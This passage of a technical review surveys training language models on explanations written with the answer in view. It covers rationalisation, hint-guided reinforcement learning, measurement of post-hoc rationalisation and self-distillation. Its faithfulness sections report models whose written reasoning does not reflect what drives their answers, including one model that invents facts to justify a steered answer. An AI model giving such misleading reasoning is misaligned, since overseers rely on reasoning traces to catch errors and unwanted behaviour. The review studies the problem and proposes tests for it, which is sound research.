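Rationalisation depends more on the answer key than filtering does. When the key is wrong, filtering mostly discards good attempts, whereas rationalisation has the model argue for the wrong answer and then trains it on that argument. Errors in the key are also concentrated among the questions where the model's answer doesn't match it. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and the model matches the key on 780 others. The key is then wrong for 2% of all the questions but 9% of the 220 that go on to rationalisation.

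Ambiguous questions in CommonsenseQA cause similar problems. In one, Billy bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the options for where he was include an airport and a train station. The answer key lists the train station. One model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was the train station.

The model must also start out better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse, because correct guesses pass the filter. If a model truly works out 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets 36% right with five options, and 44% of its accepted rationales come from lucky guesses. With two options it gets 60% right, and two thirds of the accepted rationales come from lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues say STaR struggles with yes-or-no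 decisions for this reason, and they had no remedy.

Step 4 of the loop is a weaker filter still, since a model can pass it by copying the hint. All the faulty rationales that Zelikman and colleagues collected ended in the correct answer:

- Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer was increased knowledge. It gave no reason to prefer this to the other options.
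- Asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, it observed that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree.
- Asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or texts, it restated the question and gave the answer, with no reasoning in between.

The argument about Billy came from an experiment that included some hinted prompts in the training data to preserve the model's ability to rationalise. The model learned that the hint was always right and stopped connecting its reasoning to its answer.

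Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those of the untrained model than the other way round. But this test covered only questions that both models had answered correctly without a hint, so it didn't measure how good the rationalised explanations were.

The last assumption is that a model without the hint can learn from text written with it. Sometimes the text reveals that there was a hint. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports rationales that justified the verdict "malicious" by saying that the prompt had provided the answer. The remedy was a more detailed prompt and a language model filter that kept only explanations that read like independent analysis. *SkillFactory* (2025) forbids any mention of the hint and discards responses containing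 the word "hint". Its prompt suggests writing instead that something does not feel right and that it may be worth trying again.

These filters remove the evidence of the hint but not its influence. An explanation can make a lucky choice at the first step, one the model would never make unaided, without mentioning the answer at all. Passing for independent analysis may even make such a rationale harder to catch. (The next section covers experiments that measure what models learn from this kind of text.)

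Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, defend training on answer-guided explanations. They argue that a good training example should be likely under the current policy and make the correct answer more likely. Explanations the model writes after seeing the answer are closer to its usual style than human experts' solutions are, and better than its own failed attempts. Zhou and colleagues use these explanations as chosen responses in DPO and as extra successes in GRPO, and report better results than with expert solutions on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

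The theory behind the first condition is less convincing. It splits the benefit of an update into its effect on the training example and its effects on every other response and question. The first part shrinks as the example becomes less likely, and the argument assumes the second is negligible. But improvement on new problems comes entirely from the second part. The other condition also has a weakness, because a rationale that simply states the answer makes that answer almost certain to follow.

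### Hints for problems the model never solves

GRPO has the same problem as STaR without rationalisation, because a group whose answers are all wrong gives no gradient. Since 2025, several methods have added hints to reinforcement learning to address this. Most of them reveal less than STaR did, and some keep the hint in the prompt during the update.

How much to reveal depends on the group. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers is

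1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures when each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 of succeeding. With eight attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. A hint that gives everything away is therefore as useless as no hint on a problem the model almost always fails.

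SAGE starts from a reference solution, which the policy condenses into a plan. If every attempt at a problem fails, the policy tries again with a weak hint, then with stronger ones, up to three levels. Compared with GRPO, SAGE raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 1.2 and 1.3 points for two Qwen models. With Llama, the share of training problems that never produced a correct attempt fell from 40.2% to 30.0%. Part of that fall is automatic because SAGE's attempts include those made with hints. Training with SAGE took 2.3 times as long in a test on one of the Qwen models, while a lighter version that adjusts hints once per pass through the data took 1.2 times as long.

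SAGE keeps the hint in the prompt when it raises the probability of a successful response, whereas STaR removes it. Liao and colleagues tested removal on very hard problems. They let the policy see the hint while writing responses, then deleted the hint for the update. Average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint was kept. This suggests that deleting the hint lowers accuracy in GRPO, which assumes that the responses came from the policy and prompt it is updating. The result is weaker evidence about STaR, which only imitates successful responses and doesn't lower the probability of failed ones.

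STaR removes the hint before training, so the model learns from the kind of prompt it will face in use, but on text it wouldn't have written in response to that prompt. SAGE keeps the hint, so the text suits the prompt. Since users will never supply a hint, SAGE depends on the skill carrying over without one.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on each hard problem alongside a copy that includes the opening of a reference solution, human-written or otherwise. The model continues from that opening, which is never a training target. On a set of hard problems, POPE solved 10% more than standard reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per problem. Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer from guided to unguided problems to two abilities: following the instruction to build on the opening, and going back over earlier steps while reasoning. Both bring the guided attempts closer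 to situations the model can reach alone. On recent competition problems, pass@1 reached as much as 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model, though that gap includes any gain that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced.

A hint can also come from the answer alone. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, in which the model explains why the known answer is correct, as in STaR, and then reduces the explanation to a general cue about the knowledge required. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model makes a new group of attempts, all but one with the cue. These cues worked better than hints that revealed the answer.

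The timing of hints also mattered, as did the choice of problems. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, a small Llama model scored 56.9% when trained with GRPO without hints. It scored 58.0% when hints were added only after GRPO had stopped improving, and only on problems where every attempt failed. It scored lower than with no hints when hints on such problems began at the start of training (56.1%) or when late hints were given on every problem (53.1%).

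NuRL also raised pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 63.6% to 69.7%. Chen, Peng and colleagues interpret this as extending what the model can solve, but more varied answers alone could produce the same gain. GPQA questions have four options, so 1,024 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) builds each hint from the model's wrong reasoning, its wrong answer and the true answer, so the hint can address the particular mistake. To avoid giving away the answer, hints must leave out option letters in multiple-choice questions, final figures in arithmetic, and words such as "plausible" in a task that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

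Evidence conflicts on whether training on easier problems can help when there are no reference solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph-search task that their model never solved at first. Finer-grained rewards and incentives for variety did not help, but adding easier examples eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones. In mathematics, Qu and colleagues found that mixing 256 easier problems with 256 hard ones sped up early progress, but the model ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on those alone. Training kept improving the model's performance on the easy problems, where rewards were already available.

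The difference may come from how much the easy and hard problems have in common. Small and large graph searches need the same procedure, whereas two competition problems may share little beyond their subject. Qu and colleagues' smallest experiment is consistent with this. When the model trained on one hard problem and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still learned the hard problem more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. Only the partial solution made it learn faster.

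## What a model learns from explanations written with the answer in view

Rationalisation trains a model on explanations written with the answer in view, but users will supply only the question. This mismatch is the main objection to rationalised data. A model that can see the answer can write an explanation that leads directly to it, skips the alternatives and sounds certain throughout. Training on such explanations may teach post-hoc rationalisation, which means justifying an answer already chosen instead of deriving it.

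The objection is that seeing the answer shapes the explanation, that a student (the model trained on these explanations) performs worse as a result, and that the student's stated reasoning becomes less faithful, meaning a poorer guide to what drives its answers. There is strong evidence that the visible answer shapes the text, but the evidence on performance is mixed, and the effect on faithfulness is the least tested.

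### Measuring the answer's influence on the text

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a strong model, Qwen3-Max, write and refine a reference answer to each. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters then wrote explanations with that answer in view. Peng and colleagues scored about 5,000 explanations per method on three measures.

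Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the explanation. It ignores words already in the question and gives rarer words more weight. If the remaining words have weights of 2, 3 and 5, and the explanation uses the words weighted 2 and 5, the score is 0.7. The measure can't detect copying in multiple-choice questions because the correct option is part of the question, so it would ignore "grocery cart" in the earlier question about grapes.

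Trajectory anchoring is the drop in uncertainty about the next token when the answer is visible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H, which is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and 1 bit when two are. For a question x, an answer y and an explanation r,

trajectory anchoring = average over positions t of [H(next token | x, r up to t) − H(next token | x, y, r up to t)]

If seeing the answer narrows the model's choice from four equally likely tokens to two, the entropy at that position drops by 1 bit. Peng and colleagues measured this drop at only five points in each explanation, from 10% to 90% of the way through, to save computation.

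Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to recover once one has read the explanation:

probabilistic anchoring = 1 − (surprisal of y given x and r) / (surprisal of y given x)

Surprisal is the negative log of a token's probability, averaged here over the answer's tokens. If the explanation lowers surprisal from 2 bits per token to 1.5, the score is 0.25. Negative scores count as 0.

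The visible answer made a large difference. The average entropy drop was about 0.02 for explanations written without the answer and 0.32 for those written with it. The explanations removed 0.3% of the answer's surprisal in the first case and 5.8% in the second. (Both percentages are low because the answers were long, open-ended responses that no short explanation could pin down word for word.)

An explanation can score high on recoverability simply because its reasoning is sound. A sound derivation of a sum makes the result almost certain, so it would score close to 1 even if the model had never seen the answer. The score is therefore informative only when compared with scores for explanations of the same questions written without the answer. How much the answer influences the explanation also varies with the setting. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to use the answer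 sometimes wrote much the same reasoning as it would have without it, and changed only the conclusion.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to forbid the model to reveal what it knows, as some of the methods in the last section do. Peng and colleagues tried telling the model three times in the prompt not to state or hint at the solution in its explanation. In a stronger version, they added that the "Almighty Ruler" would punish any leak. The table gives the results on a common scale, where 0 is the average for explanations written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods.

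| Instruction to the model | Answer words in the text | Drop in uncertainty | Recoverability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

When the model hid the answer it had been shown, its explanations contained slightly fewer answer words, but the answer had more effect on which token came next. Peng and colleagues explain this by analogy with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try not to think of a white bear find the thought harder to avoid. To keep the answer out of the text, the model has to continually check what would reveal it, so the answer affects more of its choices.

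This mechanism is a hypothesis. It predicts, for example, that a model told to hide the answer will attend more to it while writing. Peng and colleagues leave that prediction for others to test. A simpler explanation would also fit, namely that text that avoids certain words depends on which words they are, whether or not the model does anything like monitoring.

The effect is also less secure than the table suggests. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the drop in uncertainty grew only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier version of the work used another measure, based on how entropy varies along the explanation, and most of the rise disappeared when the researchers recalibrated that measure against explanations written without the answer. Two language models also rated 500 explanations for dependence on the answer. With the plain instruction,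 dependence was slightly lower according to one model and slightly higher according to the other. It is safer to conclude that hiding the answer fails to remove its influence than that hiding it increases that influence.

### Writing an outline first

Structural skeleton-guided reasoning (SSR), in the last row of the table, gives the model a plan to follow rather than an answer to avoid. With the question and answer in view, the model first writes an outline of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags (such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack) and a short description of an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step.

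If the question is which of two loans is cheaper, the outline might be to plan which costs to count, infer each loan's total, evaluate whether the fees change the ranking, and summarise. The same outline would work if the other loan were cheaper, so it reveals little about the answer.

All three measures fell with SSR. The share of explanations that scored below 50 on both the drop in uncertainty and the recoverability of the answer rose from 38% to 55%. But the answer stays in view while the model writes the full reasoning, so it can still influence the text. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the outline, but they have no such limit for the full reasoning. Hiding the answer once the outline is complete would test this influence directly, but they did not report such a test.

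Models also didn't follow the SSR prompt reliably, sometimes omitting tags or putting results in the outline. The researchers therefore trained a model to write in this format for a second version, SSR-D. Qwen3-Max first produced reasoning for a set of questions and answers. A model with 235 billion parameters split that reasoning into steps and turned them into outlines, and the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the resulting pairs. It then wrote 100,000 new examples for the students.

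### Effects on accuracy

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned several students on 100,000 examples of each kind of explanation. The table shows the scores for one student, Qwen3-8B, on four tests. ArenaHard consists of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the responses. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation. GPQA-Diamond is a hard subset of GPQA, and AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

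| Training explanations | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The explanations with the least trace of the answer produced the best students. The pattern is less clear for the prompts that hid the answer. They increased the drop in uncertainty, which should have lowered the students' scores, but scores fell only on MultiChallenge and were the same or slightly higher elsewhere. A larger student, Qwen3-32B, did score lower on AIME, with 49.2 after the threats compared with 56.7 after neutral explanations.

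The fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 is the most alarming result. Peng and colleagues suggest that the neutral explanations taught the student harmful reasoning habits, but the experiment can't establish that. They say the training questions included little mathematics at this level, and they did not give AIME to any student trained on reasoning written without the answer. Training on short text could also have hurt the student, whether or not the writer saw the answer. In the measurements on the 4-billion-parameter model, explanations averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and a reasoning model usually writes far more than that on a competition problem.

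A smaller experiment, with 16,000 examples and only ArenaHard as the test, does include reasoning written without the answer:

| Training explanations | Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | Kimi 2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three written without the answer | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Neutral, answer visible | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| SSR, answer visible | 48.2 | 39.6 |
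| SSR-D, answer visible | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Here, making the answer visible lowered scores by 1.2 points with one teacher and 2.4 with the other. With an outline, explanations written with the answer in view did better than those written without it. SSR-D's larger gain is harder to interpret because its writer had extra training. As written in the paper, the SSR-D loss also keeps the answer in the student's prompt during training, so the student may not have faced the usual mismatch.

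These results also support a defence of rationalisation. Textbook writers know the answers to their worked examples, and a good derivation can still teach a reader who doesn't. The gains that STaR and ExPO made with explanations written with the answer in view support this defence too.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) asked models to predict which of two research ideas had scored higher on a benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 25.3% when it reasoned before answering.

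Mule and colleagues then fine-tuned it on two sets of explanations. The first had 170, which a language model had extracted from papers that compared the two methods and explained the outcome afterwards. Accuracy rose to 37.5%. The second had 2,738 examples of GPT-5's reasoning, written without seeing the results and filtered to keep only those that ended in the right prediction. Accuracy with this set was 25.5%, almost no improvement. Explanations written in hindsight worked better here, even though there were far fewer of them. But the researchers who wrote them had run the experiments and might know why one method won, while a model that sees only the label does not.

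Training on the labels alone reached 77.1% accuracy. That run used the full training set of 10,619 pairs, so it doesn't show that explanations are worse than labels when the training sets are the same size. Even so, the result means that a rise in accuracy after training on explanations is weak evidence that they were the best use of the data.

### Effects on faithfulness

A student could keep its accuracy and still become harder to oversee. Developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning to find mistakes and signs of unwanted behaviour. This is much easier than interpreting the activity inside a network, but it only works if the reasoning reflects what drives the answer.

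Deployed models already rationalise on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, each pair asking for the same comparison in opposite directions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly said no. For the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly said no again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it said no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

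Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ. Unfaithful pairs might also arise because a question's wording changes which facts a model recalls, without any prior commitment to an answer, though the researchers found signs of the lean inside models before the reasoning began.

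In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such commitments directly. They gave yes-or-no questions to five small models and recorded each model's internal activity just before it started to reason. They then took the average difference in activity between cases that ended in "yes" and cases that ended in "no", and used that direction as a probe to predict new answers. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, but from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most.

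Cox and colleagues then added this direction to the model's activity as it wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. The model sometimes invented a fact to suit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But they kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from directly influencing that one token. In the only reasoning model they tested, the probe worked to some extent, but changing the activity rarely changed the answer.

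An early commitment to an answer does not always decide the outcome either. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But inserting mistaken reasoning instead changed over half of every model's answers on the anachronism task.

A model's confidence before it reasons seems to matter too. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) used the probabilities a model assigns to the options before any reasoning as a proxy for its beliefs. On CommonsenseQA, when Mistral-7B was more confident at the start, it produced shorter reasoning with less argument against the other options, and it ended with its original choice more often. Answers that were confidently wrong at the start tended to stay wrong after reasoning. These are correlations in small models, but CommonsenseQA is also where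 rationalisation gave STaR its clearest gain outside arithmetic. Better accuracy on such a task may be weak evidence that the model has learned to reason its way to answers.

After reinforcement learning, too, a model's answers may not depend on the reasoning it writes. When Mule and colleagues rewarded a model for correct predictions and for following a format, without first training it on explanations, it stopped writing reasoning partway through. They added a penalty for short responses, and it began to repeat three or four sentences before its prediction. This model still scored 72.7%, so its predictions can hardly have come from the written argument. Two others, which had first trained on the 170 explanations, both scored 71.4%. One wrote coherent reasoning, while the other drifted into superficial claims, for example that an idea was better because it was more recent, though the descriptions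 gave no dates.

These results make it plausible that rationalised data would reduce faithfulness, since each example pairs a known answer with an argument for it. But none of these experiments trained one student on explanations written with the answer in view and a matching student on explanations written without it, then compared how faithful their own reasoning was. Peng and colleagues' judges rated explanations written with the answer in view, not the reasoning students later wrote without it. Zelikman and colleagues saw a model stop connecting its reasoning to its answers, but only after they had left some hinted prompts in its training data. Arcuschin and colleagues found inconsistent answers on 3.3% of pairs in a Llama model that had only been pre-trained, compared with 2.1% in a later version tuned to follow instructions. Some post-hoc rationalisation therefore exists before any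 training on rationalised data, and a study would have to show that such data increases it.

### Tests before and after training

A developer can check the explanations before training on them, and then test the student model. The most useful control is a second student trained on the same questions, using reasoning that was written without access to the answer and that ideally reaches the same final answers at a similar length. Running each test on both students separates the effect of the visible answer from habits the model already had.

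Three tests apply to the explanations:

- Swap the answer. Give the writer a wrong answer to the same question and see whether it argues for that just as smoothly. Generate two explanations for the correct answer as well, because samples differ even when nothing has changed. The choice of comparison matters: in Peng and colleagues' version, matching word sequences barely distinguished neutral explanations from SSR's (0.81 and 0.80, where higher means more change), while overlap in content words separated them a little better (0.90 and 0.86).
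- Measure the drop in uncertainty at five points in each explanation, with and without the answer in the prompt. This requires access to token probabilities. Explanations written without the answer provide the baseline.
- Have a judge read each explanation twice. On the first reading, it sees only the question and the explanation, and rates whether the derivation stands on its own. On the second, it also sees the answer and rates how far that answer drives the text. Peng and colleagues' two judges used the scale differently, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

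The student needs separate tests, without the answer in the prompt. These should measure accuracy on tasks unlike the training data as well, because Peng and colleagues saw the largest losses there. Accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness, though. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled the reasoning of four models and judged it unfaithful in 185 of the 790 cases (23%) where the answer was correct.

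- Reverse the question. Ask whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, about ten times each, and count the pairs that mostly get the same answer. Remove questions where that could be reasonable, such as comparisons between equal quantities.
- Compare answers before and after reasoning. Record the probability the student gives each option when it answers directly, then let it reason. If reasoning almost never changes a confident wrong answer, it may only be defending the first choice.
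- Damage the reasoning. Insert a mistake or delete a step, let the student finish, and see whether the answer changes. This works best where each step depends on the last. Shen and colleagues scored detection methods by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a method finds most unfaithful cases and raises few false alarms. For Llama 3.1 8B, inserting mistakes scored 66.7 on algebra problems and 51.6 on biology questions.
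- Ask a language model to judge whether the reasoning looks faithful. Judges scored highest overall in the same comparison, reaching 77.7 on logic questions for Llama 3.1 8B but only 54.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experts had also made their labels by reading the text, which favours methods that do the same, so a judge may miss rationalisation that leaves no visible sign.

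## Using an answer-informed copy of the model to correct failed attempts

On-policy self-distillation keeps a failed attempt and uses the answer to score it, whereas rationalisation replaces the attempt with a new explanation. The policy, which this literature calls the student, first writes an attempt without help. A copy of the same model, the teacher, then computes next-token probabilities for that attempt with a worked solution or an error message in its prompt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. The extra material is privileged information, available to the teacher during training but not available when the model is used.

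In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities of a larger one. Here the teacher is no more capable than the student but has been given the answer. The method therefore assumes that a model with the answer can show where an attempt went wrong. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from human learners, who can read the solution to a problem they got wrong and find the faulty step. Later experiments in 2026 tested whether language models can do the same, and the results were mostly discouraging.

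### Scoring an attempt token by token

In Zhao and colleagues' version, one training step runs as follows:

1. The student receives the problem x and samples an attempt ŷ.
2. The teacher receives x, a reference solution y* and a request to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. The software feeds it the student's attempt, as though the teacher were writing it, and records the probability of every possible next token at each position.
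3. The loss measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are at each position n, and averages over the attempt:

loss = average over n of D( p_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ before n), p_student(· | x, ŷ before n) )

4. The update changes only the student. The teacher stays a frozen copy of the starting model, which Zhao and colleagues found more stable than a teacher that changes with the student.

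The distance D usually comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the vocabulary, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q changes its value. Forward KL puts the teacher first and mainly penalises the student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL swaps the order and mainly penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

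Zhao and colleagues illustrate their prompts with the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The reference solution finds f′(x) = 6x + 2 and an answer of 14. Suppose the student has written "f′(x) = 6x" and then picks a minus sign. With invented probabilities, the position might look like this:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the forward KL | Student minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
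| plus sign | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.529 | −0.40 |
| minus sign | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.104 | +0.35 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.035 | +0.05 |

The terms add up to a forward KL of 0.39, and the reverse KL is 0.61. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, shows that the gradient on each token's raw score is proportional to the last column. A step against the gradient therefore raises the plus sign's score and lowers the minus sign's.

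From the next position on, the minus sign is part of the text, and the teacher has to predict the rest of an attempt it would rarely have written. Its most likely continuation might build on the mistake, correct it, or return to the wording of the reference solution.

A later version of the loss uses forward KL and caps each token's term at 0.05 so that no single token dominates. In the example, the term for the plus sign is far above the cap, so it has no gradient, and the two remaining terms push the student slightly away from the plus sign. As written, the formula can therefore cancel a correction where the teacher is most confident that one is needed.

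This method avoids one weakness of rationalisation, because the student trains on the kind of text it will produce in use. The attempt also doesn't need to be graded, so a problem the student always fails still produces a gradient, even from a single attempt. But the visible answer can influence the teacher's probabilities, as it influenced the explanations in Peng and colleagues' measurements. A low probability may mean that a step is wrong, or only that the reference solution uses a different method.

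### The original claims

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with 16 samples per problem.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 28.0% | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 30.5% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
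| Self-distillation | 30.4% | 50.6% | 52.2% |

Self-distillation used one attempt per problem, compared with GRPO's eight, and its attempts were shorter, so the student generated far fewer tokens. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in tokens. Robert and Qader cite timings for the 8B model of 20.6 seconds per step for self-distillation and 11.2 for GRPO.

The lead over GRPO is at most one point, which is small for tests like these. A year's AIME set has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between two random seeds on such benchmarks. They also note that Qwen models can improve even when the training signal is random, so a result on Qwen alone is weak evidence that the method works.

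Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, put feedback on the attempt in the teacher's prompt. In one example, the student writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then gives lower probabilities to a few tokens, mostly where the code needs to change. Each token gets its own advantage, equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, whereas GRPO uses one advantage for the whole attempt. In the derivative example, the minus sign would get an advantage of ln(0.05/0.40), or −2.08, and the plus sign would get +0.59.

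On programming problems with error messages as feedback, their method (SDPO) reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO. It also worked on very hard problems before the model had found any solution, because error messages are informative even when every attempt fails. When the environment returns only a score, SDPO instead shows the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. In that setting, it averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO finished ahead on biology with both models tested.

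In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put a demonstration in the teacher's prompt. They aim to teach a model new skills without losing old ones, so they measure accuracy on both the new task and earlier tasks. After each step, they mix a small share of the student's weights into the teacher's.

### Can the teacher find the mistake?

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the assumption directly in an audit, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They used the same three sizes of Qwen3 and separated several abilities that the method needs.

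The teacher was certainly able to make use of a solution. Qiu and Agarwal chose hard problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts and gave the teacher four new tries. In a second test, they cut off the student's attempts just after a verified error and had the teacher continue from there. A continuation counted as a success only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

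| Teacher's prompt | Hard problems, 4B | Recovery after an error, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 1.14% | 66.0% |
| Solution to another problem | 1.70% | 51.0% |
| Solution to this problem | 64.20% | 88.5% |

The other two sizes showed the same pattern. The unrelated solution made recovery worse, so the benefit came from the right solution and not from extra mathematical text in the prompt. However, some of the success on hard problems was copying. Across the sizes, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied solution, and judges considered only 45.7% to be self-contained.

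A teacher can recover from an error without detecting it, by using the solution to solve the problem again. Qiu and Agarwal therefore tested error detection separately, using 200 pairs of partial attempts for each model size. In each pair, one attempt stopped before the first error and the other just after it, and the teacher had to classify each as correct so far or not. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The 4B and 8B teachers flagged fewer with the solution than without it.

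That test may understate what the teacher contributes, because it counted replies in the wrong format as failures. It also relied on the teacher's stated verdicts, while self-distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. A teacher might lower the probability of a faulty token without being able to name the fault. Two further tests measured the probabilities directly.

The first test measured whether the teacher and student disagree more on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the score was close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give. Averages over hundreds of tokens could hide a useful signal at a few of them, so the second test focused on the point just before a verified error. The student wrote four continuations from there, and Qiu and Agarwal compared two ways of choosing among them. At 1.7B, choosing the continuation whose tokens the teacher favoured most, relative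 to the student, led to success more often than following the student's own preference (63.1% compared with 57.4%). At 4B and 8B, it made no clear difference.

Some of the teacher's suggestions are good corrections. At 135 positions in the 4B model's attempts, using hindsight to pick the better of the student's preferred token and the teacher's would have raised the success rate by an estimated 11.3 percentage points. But a separate model trained to make that choice did no better than chance. The loss pushes the student toward the teacher at every position, without filtering out bad suggestions.

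### Removing the solution from the teacher's prompt

If the solution drives the improvement, removing it should make the teacher worse. Qwen3 complicates this test because it can either write a long block of reasoning before its response (thinking on) or respond directly (thinking off). A teacher with thinking on gives different probabilities from a student with thinking off, even when neither has the solution.

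Qiu and Agarwal used teachers with thinking on to train students with thinking off, and varied only whether the teacher saw the solution. The table gives the students' average accuracy on five recent competition sets, also with thinking off.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.67% | 16.08% | 18.35% |
| Teacher with the solution | 8.51% | 28.66% | 36.07% |
| Teacher without the solution | 9.87% | 43.87% | 44.67% |
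| Untrained model with thinking on | 36.26% | 60.42% | 62.52% |

At 4B and 8B, students learned much more from the teacher that had no solution. (The difference at 1.7B could be chance.) The last row shows that the untrained model already did better with thinking on, and training seems to have improved direct responses by carrying over some of that ability. Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage" and leave open how it works.

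The solution did help early on. Students taught with it led by 1 to 2 points after 20 training steps, but they trailed by step 100. In the final test with thinking on, the two groups scored less than a point apart at 4B and 8B, while at 1.7B the students taught with the solution scored 2.6 points higher.

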